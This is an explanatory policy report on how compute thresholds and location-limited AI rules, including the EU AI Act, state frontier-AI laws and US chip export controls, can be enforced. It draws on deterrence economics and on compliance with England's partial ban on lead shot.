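# Enforcing AI rules that apply only above a compute threshold or in certain places

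## Which AI rules depend on a threshold or a place

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal rule applies, either to an AI model or to the hardware behind it. A location-limited rule applies only in certain places, or to goods and services going to those places or firms based there. Since 2022, the European Union, the United States government and three American states have written rules of one or both kinds for advanced AI. The rules are deliberately narrow and usually don't cover a university group or a start-up that adapts somebody else's model. Regulators can enforce these rules only if they can tell who is subject to them.

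### Training, inference and hardware

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes a large amount of data. This process is called training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer needs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

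The Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need about 10,000 A100s running at full rated speed for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American state laws. Newer chips are faster, but the work still takes a cluster, which is thousands of chips joined into one machine by a fast network. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which do many calculations at once.

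Developers train AI models in stages, starting with pre-training on broad data, which gives a model its general knowledge. They then improve it for particular tasks through fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Inference is the computation that produces each output when people use the finished model. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model answers so many requests that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

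### Why compute became the trigger

Lawmakers who worry about dangerous models would like to act before release, and preferably before the model is trained. They cannot test an untrained model's abilities, but they can ask how much compute the developer plans to use, because the developer has to budget for the chips in advance. Heim and Koessler give this as one of the main advantages of compute over other measures. They add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could check the amount without learning the developer's trade secrets. Another advantage is that a high threshold covers only developers with a great deal of money.

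Compute is also a rough indicator of capability. Researchers have found that as compute, data and model size increase together, a model's prediction error on new data falls along a fairly smooth curve. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to how the tests are scored. Either way, a regulator can infer a model's general class from its training compute, but very little about any particular danger.

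For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs. They concede that the filter weakens over time because better algorithms get the same result from less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that this gain is equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that pace, a developer three years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only about 6 × 10^24, which is below every threshold now in law.

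A sharper criticism is that training-compute thresholds ignore inference. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them, and none of this adds to its training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked American order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That would invalidate a rule that treated training compute as a direct measure of a model's danger. It is less of a problem for a first filter, which needs only a correlation between the two, and Ansari also accepts thresholds as a useful pre-screen.

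### Three kinds of line

A legislator can draw the line on the training run, on the hardware, or on the destination or customer.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Including integer operations matters because a developer could in principle train with whole-number arithmetic, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so coverage can begin before there is a model to examine.

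New York uses the same wording in the amended text of its RAISE Act (S. 8828; New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois closely follows both states in its definitions and thresholds, according to a law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler report that training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a factor of ten equalled roughly twenty months of growth. A model that passes the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", whereas in the American states the number is part of the definition.

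The three states also apply a revenue test. The heavier duties fall only on a "large" developer, one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by compute, then replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train a model using well over 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties.

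A hardware threshold applies to the machines, whatever their owner does with them. It can cover a whole cluster or a single chip. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score from rising merely because it was rated on shorter numbers. An A100 performing 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,992. In 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, added a second test, on performance density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the agency wanted to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of a larger number of smaller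 chips.

The remaining kind of rule depends on where a chip goes and who gets it. Before November 2026 American exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese firm could easily get round a list of countries by taking delivery through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore, so since November 2023 the licence requirement has also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company receives the chips. BIS restated this in May 2026, in guidance that Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) summarises.

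In practice, lawmakers combine these criteria. An export licence depends on both the chip and the buyer. New York's law has a numerical threshold and also limits its coverage to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The main rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
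| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
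| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California and New York | Much as in California; large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
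| US export controls on AI chips | Chip above a performance line, plus a listed destination or a customer based in China, Macau or another embargoed country | Obtain a licence before export | In force; extended in November 2026 |

The state laws are close copies of one another, and the largest difference is that Illinois requires an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond California and New York, where no outsider has to confirm that a developer did what it publicly said it would. The November 2026 extension of the export controls covers, among other things, chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese firms use remotely.

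President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies had to tell the government about current or planned training above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of safety tests. Under a separate threshold, they also had to report merely possessing a large computing cluster. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but the state laws still use its 10^26 figure.

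The AI Diffusion Rule also depended on location, but it covered far more countries. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to limit chip exports to countries it sorted into tiers. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. BIS never enforced it and did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026, according to the agency's page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether exporters would have obeyed it.

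### Reporting rules and prohibitions

None of the four laws on training runs forbids training above its threshold. A developer that passes 10^26 operations in California may finish, use and sell the model if it publishes certain documents and reports certain incidents. The European rules also require developers to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but still allow them to proceed.

Such a rule gives a large developer little reason to evade it. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires them to do what they were already doing. It still imposes some burdens, since published documents can embarrass a company or help a plaintiff, an annual audit takes staff time, and a false statement about safety violates the statute. A developer might shrink a planned training run that would slightly exceed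 the threshold to avoid these burdens. But a company that has spent heavily on a run would gain little by hiding it from a regulator who would have let it go ahead. Penalties can be modest for the same reason. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois caps them at $1 million for a first violation.

Some proposals would instead prohibit training above a threshold by international agreement. A developer who obeyed would give up the model and any income from it, and a government might think it was giving up a military advantage as well. The more valuable the forbidden model, the more there would be to gain by evading the ban. Developers may find it worthwhile to hide a run, split it among several sites, or move it to a country outside the agreement. Even if the threshold were worded identically to California's, the regulator's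 task would be far harder, because many more people would have a reason to look for gaps. Good compliance with the state laws, if it comes, will therefore be weak evidence of how well a prohibition would work.

Export controls fall between the two. A licence requirement is a ban with exceptions, and its severity depends on how often the government grants licences. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips to case-by-case review. A Chinese developer who cannot get a licence loses access to the chips, which is a much stronger motive for evasion than a duty to publish a report. Of the rules in the table, export controls therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether a narrow prohibition on AI can be enforced.

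## What it takes to enforce a narrow rule

A rule is enforceable if a regulator can get most of the firms it binds to obey it, including firms that would gain by disobeying, at a cost the public will accept. Enforceability is separate from effectiveness, which is whether obeying the rule reduces the danger. Suppose every developer in Europe reports its training compute honestly, and one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons. The 10^25 threshold would miss that model even though every developer had complied.

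Critics of export controls often group failures of enforcement with problems that enforcement can't fix. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists three things that have undermined chips as a chokepoint: algorithmic adaptation, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market. Better policing might reduce the last two. Algorithmic adaptation, in which developers learn to manage with less compute, would continue even if every exporter obeyed the law.

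Whether a rule is legally valid is a separate question from whether it can be policed. A court can strike down even an easily policed rule if the body that made it lacked the authority to do so or a higher law forbids it. In *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (Brookings, 2023), John Villasenor doubted that any federal or state agency in the United States had clear authority to halt the training of large models. He expected an immediate court challenge, partly on free-speech grounds.

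### Four conditions

A regulator can enforce a narrow rule only if the law states exactly where the line is and somebody can observe when a firm crosses it. The regulator must also be able to trace the crossing to a person or firm within its reach, and the penalty the firm expects must exceed what it would gain by breaking the rule.

An exact line lets a developer work out in advance whether the rule applies, and it leaves less to argue about in court. California wrote this aim into SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the department must consider whether developers can determine before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold such as 10^26 operations is simple but harder to verify,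 because the developer holds most of the records that an outsider would need to check the total.

It is much easier to observe when a threshold or boundary has been crossed under some rules than under others. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, describe a chip shipment crossing a border as relatively easy to verify. Checking whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments is harder, and an agency then depends on audits, investigations or whistleblowers. Training compute is currently closer to the harder case. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States under its revoked order and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them.

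Tracing matters because a court needs a defendant it can identify and compel to pay. As Curl and Rozenshtein point out, many of the people who might misuse AI are anonymous or work for foreign governments. An agency with the legal authority, expertise and budget also has to bring the case.

Weaknesses in these conditions multiply. If there is a 50% chance that anyone notices a breach, a 50% chance that the regulator can then trace it, and a 50% chance that the regulator then wins in court, the firm faces only a 12.5% chance of paying a penalty. Vague wording lowers that chance further, because the firm can argue that the rule draws the line somewhere else.

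### Violation, avoidance and displacement

Firms affected by US export controls have responded in three ways. The simplest is violation, as when a smuggler ships controlled chips to China without a licence.

Avoidance means lawfully rearranging an activity so that it falls outside the rule. For example, Nvidia designed its H20 chip to meet American export requirements, according to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington.

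Displacement occurs when an activity moves to a place, product or actor that the rule does not cover. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper on training-compute thresholds discussed above, described an example in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule. A company can build a data centre in Malaysia, and a developer barred from buying the chips can use them remotely. Heim said the rule did not deal with this.

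More inspectors and larger fines can reduce violations, but not avoidance or displacement, which are lawful. The government can only reduce those by extending the rule to cover them. According to ITIF, it did this in 2025, when new restrictions effectively banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss. The November 2026 extension did the same for chips that Chinese firms use remotely. After such a change, conduct that was lawful displacement can become a violation.

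A low number of violations is weak evidence that a rule is working, because firms may be obeying it only by finding a lawful way around it. Whether such avoidance is a failure depends on the rule's purpose. If a developer cuts a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 operations, lawmakers who wanted to prevent very large runs get most of what they wanted, but those who wanted information about the most capable models do not get it.

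### When a penalty deters

The usual analysis of deterrence comes from an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U a function that converts money into utility. The expected utility of offending is then:

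p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a firm that cares only about the average financial result, and not about risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. Let g be the firm's gain from the breach, meaning the difference between Y and what it would earn by complying. The firm complies if:

p × f > g

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking its own safety framework. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million.

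The table gives the lowest probability of punishment at which complying is cheaper than breaking the rule, assuming one violation and the maximum fine. Amounts are in dollars for California and euros for the EU.

| Gain from the breach | SB 53 (fine of 1 million) | EU, turnover of 400 million (fine of 15 million) | EU, turnover of 20 billion (fine of 600 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 50% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
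| 20 million | Fine too small at any probability | Fine too small at any probability | 3.3% |
| 1 billion | Fine too small at any probability | Fine too small at any probability | Fine too small at any probability |

A developer that concealed a serious incident to protect a $20 million contract would therefore be better off financially in California even if it was certain to pay the full $1 million fine. A court might find three violations in the same episode, such as a missing report, a false statement and a breach of the safety framework, but the maximum would still be only $3 million. Since a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, a single fine is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty clause does not mention frontier developers below the $500 million threshold, which have lighter duties.

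California's legislators had considered tougher penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier California bill would have set penalties at up to 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that used $200 million of compute, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. Such a penalty increases with the size of the run, and the gain from hiding a run probably does too.

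Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so governments may do better to invest in monitoring than to raise fines. In Becker's model, certainty matters more than severity only to offenders who enjoy risk. A 10% increase in the probability of punishment deters a risk-neutral firm exactly as much as a 10% increase in the fine, and a firm that dislikes risk responds more to the fine. Becker found that American data on serious crimes fitted risk-loving offenders, but corporations may behave differently. The probability of punishment also cannot exceed 1, so once a firm gains more than $1 million per violation, no amount of monitoring makes the SB 53 fine sufficient by itself. Monitoring is more useful under the European law, where a small chance of a very large fine can already outweigh a substantial gain.

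Becker argues that a state could cut offences almost at will by making conviction nearly certain and the punishment greater than the gain. But police, courts and prisons cost money, and at some point the spending needed to prevent one more offence exceeds the harm that offence would do. Some violations will therefore occur even under a well-enforced rule.

Besides fines, Becker counts imprisonment, restrictions on a person's occupation and the loss of a licence as sanctions, and converts each into the sum of money that would hurt the offender equally. For an AI developer, the most severe sanction might be losing access to chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out chips check the notification before providing them. A developer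 shut out of such a system would be unable to train the model, and so would gain nothing from breaking the rule.

Fines can also support a regulator's other powers. Under the EU AI Act, a developer risks the same 3% penalty if it gives the Commission misleading information, fails to carry out certain measures the Commission has requested, or denies it access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A developer therefore cannot avoid the risk of a fine by refusing to cooperate.

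### Why narrow rules might be easier to enforce

The optimistic argument begins with the physical nature of compute and ends with the small number of firms that have enough of it:

1. Training a frontier model requires an enormous amount of compute, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes.
2. Compute on this scale is detectable, because it takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity.
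3. It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set.
4. It is quantifiable. An inspector can count the chips and find out how fast they run and how their owner has connected them.
5. Only a few companies make the chips, and only a few can afford enough of them to pass a high threshold.
6. A rule with a high threshold therefore binds a small number of firms at large, visible sites, and a regulator can watch them all.

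The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says compute is useful for governance because it can be detected, withheld from users and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Curl and Rozenshtein add that firms in a concentrated industry can usually afford to comply and have reputations to protect. A rule for every AI model would have none of these benefits, since it would apply to thousands of university groups and start-ups.

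### Why they might be harder

A narrow rule is hard to enforce because a lot of lawful activity falls just outside it. A cluster that performs 10^24 operations a day reaches 10^26 after 100 days. A run that stops on day 95 stays below the American state thresholds, but from outside the building it looks the same as the first 95 days of a run that continues to day 105 and passes them. If the law banned all training on such clusters, an inspector would only have to find one in use for training to establish a violation. Under a threshold, the inspector also has to know how many operations the run has used so far.

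Indirect evidence may not even show that training is happening. Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. A firm planning a violation also has a lawful reason to buy the chips, hire the engineers and rent the building. England's ban on lead shot poses a similar difficulty because it covers only certain birds and places, so a shooter may have lead cartridges for a legal purpose.

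A high threshold can therefore leave the regulator with fewer firms to oversee but make each firm's conduct harder to judge. How much this matters depends on what triggers the rule. A customs officer can in principle see a shipment, and a large cluster is hard to hide, but only the developer has a record of the total operations used, unless someone else counts them too.

### The sceptical case and the concentration of chips

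Villasenor was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He argued in Brookings that the government lacked the staff and technical means to check compliance, so it would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own, and it would have no easy way even to list them. Unless a whistleblower came forward, he wrote, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". In his view, data and computing power are readily accessible and have endless lawful uses, unlike the uranium and centrifuges used to make nuclear weapons, which are hard to obtain and have few uses.

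He also doubted that anyone could draw the line well. Lawmakers would have to choose a measure of size, decide who does the measuring and close the loopholes. They would also have to decide whether to cover research that lets developers build powerful systems with less training. The laws passed since then specify a measure but do not cover such research.

The objection is stronger if AI training is just a form of ordinary distributed computing, in which many machines share one task. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that every frontier language model now trains across many GPUs, and developers can also spread a run over distant sites. Scientific simulation and other commercial work use the same kinds of chips and networks. On this view, there is no separate "AI machine" to regulate, so a government would have to supervise large-scale computing in general to control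 training.

That conclusion is much more persuasive for small models than for those above 10^26 operations, because the supply of the most advanced chips is highly concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of them. The World Bank puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 70% and 95%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026. Ownership is less well documented. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said at a panel discussion that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, but Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported his remark without the underlying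 data.

These figures counter Villasenor's point about the list, because a regulator could use the sales records of a few chip companies to find most of the organisations able to train a frontier model. Frontier compute is now hard to obtain, like uranium, though it still has far more lawful uses. An unknown firm is therefore much less likely to build a secret frontier-scale cluster than his essay implies. His argument still holds for a known developer that runs a lawful cluster and understates how much compute it used, since market share doesn't show how the chips in a data centre are used.

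Concentration may also decline. Ansari warns that governments have less and less time to take advantage of it, while the technical checks they would need are still years away. Concentration does not remove the problem of borders either. Villasenor noted that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, and by Carnegie's figures, more than a quarter of the advanced clusters were already outside the United States in May 2025.

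## Lead shot in England: a ban limited by species and place

Nobody has yet measured compliance with an AI compute threshold over a long period. England's ban on lead shot is also a narrow rule, and researchers have tested compliance with it in six winters since 2001. Shot is the load of small pellets in a shotgun cartridge. Waterbirds swallow spent pellets, mistaking them for food or grit, and the lead poisons them. The Wildfowl & Wetlands Trust (WWT) is a British conservation charity that campaigns against lead shot and took part in the surveys. WWT's *Illegally shot ducks confirm lead poisoning still a serious problem* gives an estimate that lead kills one in 12 wildfowl in Europe.

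### What the law banned

*The Environmental Protection (Restriction on Use of Lead Shot) (England) Regulations 1999* took effect on September 1 of that year. They forbid firing lead shot from a shotgun below the high-water mark of ordinary spring tides, or over certain listed sites of special scientific interest, which are protected natural areas. They also forbid shooting certain birds with lead anywhere in England. According to the explanatory note, the original list included all ducks, geese and swans, as well as coot, moorhen, golden plover and common snipe. A later amendment removed the plover and the snipe, according to Land Portal's summary.

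The definitions are fairly exact. Shot counts as lead if it contains more than 1% lead. A "wild bird" is any bird of a kind that lives in or visits England in the wild, so the ban covers mallards that gamekeepers rear and release for shooting.

The Regulations banned only the use of lead shot. Anyone could still buy and carry lead cartridges, and could fire them at pheasants, partridges or clay targets away from the listed places. A shooter who had lawfully loaded a gun with lead cartridges for pheasants would commit an offence by firing one at a passing duck.

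Wales copied the English approach in 2002. Scotland's rule depends only on place. Since 2004, Scotland has banned lead shot over wetlands for any target, but shooters may still kill ducks with lead elsewhere, as GWCT's *Compliance with the law on the use of non-lead ammunition* explains. GWCT, the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust, is a research charity with close links to shooting.

The English surveys test only the species part of the ban, because a carcass doesn't show where the bird was shot. A duck shot in England that contains a fresh lead pellet is evidence of an offence wherever it fell, but a pheasant with a lead pellet could have been shot illegally over a protected marsh or legally over an ordinary field.

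### Testing ducks from game dealers

Researchers bought ducks from game dealers, butchers and supermarkets and X-rayed them to find the pellets. Many wild ducks survive being shot and carry old pellets for years, so pathologists opened the birds and picked out the shot that had entered at or just before death. They looked for pellets in the heart or lungs, beside freshly broken bones, within large areas of bleeding, or at the end of a track that still held feathers. The researchers then analysed the metal to tell lead from legal alternatives such as steel, bismuth and tungsten.

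| Winter | Ducks with recent shot | Share killed with lead | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 40 | 68% | 53–82% |
| 2008–10 (two winters) | 492 | 70% | 66–74% |
| 2013–14 | 109 | 77% | 69–85% |
| 2018–19 | 121 | 87% | 81–93% |
| 2021–22 | 133 | 69% | 61–77% |

The ranges show only the uncertainty from sample size, calculated as if each sample were random. WWT and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) ran the first survey. The environment department, Defra, paid for the second, in which researchers found lead in 344 of the 492 birds, according to RSPB's *Duck lead in the air*. The 2018–19 figure comes from WWT research reported in Rare Bird Alert's *Governement again delays ban on toxic lead shot*. *Spatial and temporal variation in the prevalence of illegal lead shot* (Strong, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest survey, which covered 176 mallards. Of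 these, 133 contained recent shot and 92 had died from lead.

Compliance never improved steadily. Some of the variation may come from the mix of species. In the 2013–14 survey, lead had killed 84% of the mallards but only 47% of the wigeon, a smaller duck. The 2021–22 sample contained only mallards, so its 69% is better compared with the earlier 84% than with the 77% for all species. That suggests some improvement, although the 2013–14 survey included only 86 mallards. Strong and colleagues compared their results with the earlier surveys and found a significant decline in lead use in the North West and the West Midlands, but no significant change elsewhere.

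Publicity had little visible effect. Shooters could have known about the Defra-funded survey by its second winter, but the share of ducks killed with lead stayed at 70%. In 2013 shooting and countryside organisations launched a campaign called Use Lead Legally, which asked members to obey the law and warned that breaking it risked a wider ban. Researchers bought the 2013–14 ducks four to seven months after the launch, and 31 of the 32 dealers they visited sold birds killed with lead.

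*Evidence of widespread illegal hunting of waterfowl in England* (Stroud, Pain and Green, 2021) estimated that shooters had illegally killed about 13 million ducks with lead shot since the ban began, an average of about 586,000 a year. That is roughly 70% of all ducks shot in England. The paper concluded that the law and efforts to promote it had reduced the use of lead in wetlands only slightly.

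### How far the samples can be trusted

Ducks on sale are not a random sample of ducks shot. Wildfowlers who hunt on the coast often belong to clubs, some of which require non-lead shot and may forbid members to sell their birds. The dealer surveys probably miss many of these wildfowlers, who may obey the law more often than others. The estimate of 13 million probably has the same bias, because it assumes about the rate of illegal shooting that the surveys found.

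The bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even if half of all ducks shot in England never reached a dealer, and all of those were killed with legal shot, 35% of all ducks shot would still have been killed illegally if 70% of the other half were killed with lead.

Some shooters objected that many of the ducks came from Scotland, where it can be legal to shoot them with lead. For the 2013–14 survey, the researchers avoided suppliers known to buy Scottish birds and asked the others where theirs came from. They couldn't prove the origin of every duck, but Scottish birds could explain the result only if dealers across England had given false answers.

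The surveys also count ducks rather than shooters, and one person on a commercial shoot may kill many birds in a day. But a separate questionnaire provides a check on them. WWT reports that the British Association for Shooting and Conservation (BASC), the shooters' own organisation, was hired to survey shooters for the Defra-funded study. Of 558 respondents whom the law required to use non-lead shot, 45% admitted they did not always use it. People tend to underreport their own offences, and these respondents were answering their own association, so it is hard to dismiss widespread violation as an invention of conservation groups.

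### Why shooters ignored the ban

In the same questionnaire, shooters gave three main reasons for using lead illegally. They did not believe lead poisoning was serious enough to justify the ban. They disliked the alternatives, which they considered expensive, ineffective or hard to find. And they did not expect to get caught. Ignorance of the law was a smaller problem, since WWT says respondents understood its spirit relatively well.

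They were right about the risk of being caught. Stroud, Pain and Green found one prosecution under the Regulations, which ended in a conviction. The offence came to light only because the shooter had killed a swan, apparently by accident. The maximum fine is level 3 on the standard scale, or £1,000. One such fine spread over 13 million ducks is less than a hundredth of a penny per bird. In Becker's model, almost any saving from using lead would exceed the expected fine.

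The authorities had the legal powers they needed to investigate. The Regulations let the government authorise inspectors to enter land and non-residential premises, examine dead birds and take samples for testing. An inspector could ask a magistrate for a warrant if an owner refused entry. The offence also covers anyone who "causes or permits" another person to break the ban, so the police could have pursued the organiser of a shoot as well as the guests who fired.

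Ministers had little independent information about compliance. In November 2001 the government told the House of Lords that organisations in its advisory group reported high compliance, that there had been no prosecutions, and that only the police had authority to enforce the ban, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. That same winter, researchers found lead in 68% of the ducks they tested. An earlier answer in Hansard shows that the Home Office court database did not separate breaches of the ban from other minor crimes. Defra later paid for a proper survey and the government promised to examine enforcement, but Stroud, Pain and Green found that no new prosecutions followed.

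### Partial and full bans in other countries

From 1986, Denmark banned lead shot only at internationally important wetlands and on ponds where people shot reared mallards. A 1993 regulation replaced this with a ban on all hunting with lead shot and on the trade and possession of lead cartridges, and became fully enforceable in 1996. *How contaminated with ammunition-derived lead is meat from European small game animals* (Pain, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main purpose was to make the wetland rule enforceable. Under the old rule, officers would have had to check individual hunters at each site.

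In 2008 a Danish researcher found that 9 of 94 pellets from mallards (9.5%) and 12 of 77 from pheasants (16%) were mainly lead. Hunters were still breaking even a full ban 12 years after it became enforceable. After an information campaign that began in 2008, the shares fell to about 2% for both species by 2016–17. The Danish studies counted pellets and the English surveys counted birds, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference between the countries is too large for the counting methods alone to explain.

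The two campaigns had very different results. By then, Danish hunters had no lawful source of new lead cartridges, while English shooters could still buy them in shops. But part of Denmark's success may come from hunters' attitudes, since their representatives had accepted the need for limits on lead as early as 1985, whereas many British shooters still doubted in 2010 that lead was a problem.

*Wildlife, human and environmental costs of using lead ammunition* lists Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Croatia as EU countries that banned lead gunshot across all or much of their territory. Five other members had no restrictions, and the rest had partial bans, such as France's ban in wetlands. Pain and colleagues compared lead levels in duck meat across several European countries and found no sign that partial bans had reduced them. They had data from too few countries for a statistical test,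 and lead in meat is only an indirect measure of compliance.

In Scotland, researchers collected discarded shotgun cartridges at several wetlands and found that about half appeared to have held lead shot, according to Raptor Persecution UK's *New study shows significant unlawful behaviour by shotgun users in Scotland* (2023). Cartridges lie close to where they were fired, so researchers can use them to check compliance with a rule about place. But the plastic cases last for years, so the date of each shot is uncertain. In a 2016 survey in Sweden, 14 years after a ban, a third of hunters said they used lead over what they considered wetlands.

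In Spain's Ebro delta, by contrast, enforcement became stricter while the law stayed partial. Spain banned lead shot in protected wetlands in 2001, but in a study between 2007 and 2011, more than 40% of the ducks with embedded shot still contained lead. Compliance then rose as park rangers increased their checks and local authorities threatened to ban hunting altogether if violations continued. The threat gave hunters a reason to police one another, because all of them would have lost access. Pain and colleagues doubt that an authority could supervise hunters this closely for long or at many sites.

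The United States offers the strongest evidence that a partial ban can work. Its federal ban covers waterfowl, so a hunter may still have lead cartridges for other game. *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research* links the ban partly to a lawsuit by the National Wildlife Federation over bald eagles, which ate crippled and poisoned waterfowl. The government finished phasing in the ban in 1991. Wardens check hunters in the field, and strict enforcement with a real chance of a penalty has worked in some places. This local evidence does not provide a national compliance rate to compare with England's, but it is evidence against blaming England's failure only on the ban being partial.

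### The EU's buffer zone and presumption

The European Union has tried to make a partial ban easier to police by changing what an officer has to prove. Regulation 2021/57, which has applied since February 2023, restricts lead gunshot "in or around wetlands", in the words of a later draft law (European Commission, 2026). The restricted area extends 100 metres beyond each wetland. Within it, the rule bans both firing lead shot and carrying it while wetland shooting or on the way there.

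Under the EU rule, anyone carrying lead cartridges in this area while shooting or going shooting is presumed to be wetland shooting unless they can show otherwise, so an officer does not have to prove what they intended to shoot. For example, a man standing 80 metres from a marsh with lead cartridges in his pocket might claim to be waiting for pheasants. Under the EU rule, he would have to prove it. In England, if the marsh is not a listed site, an officer would need evidence that he had fired lead at a protected bird.

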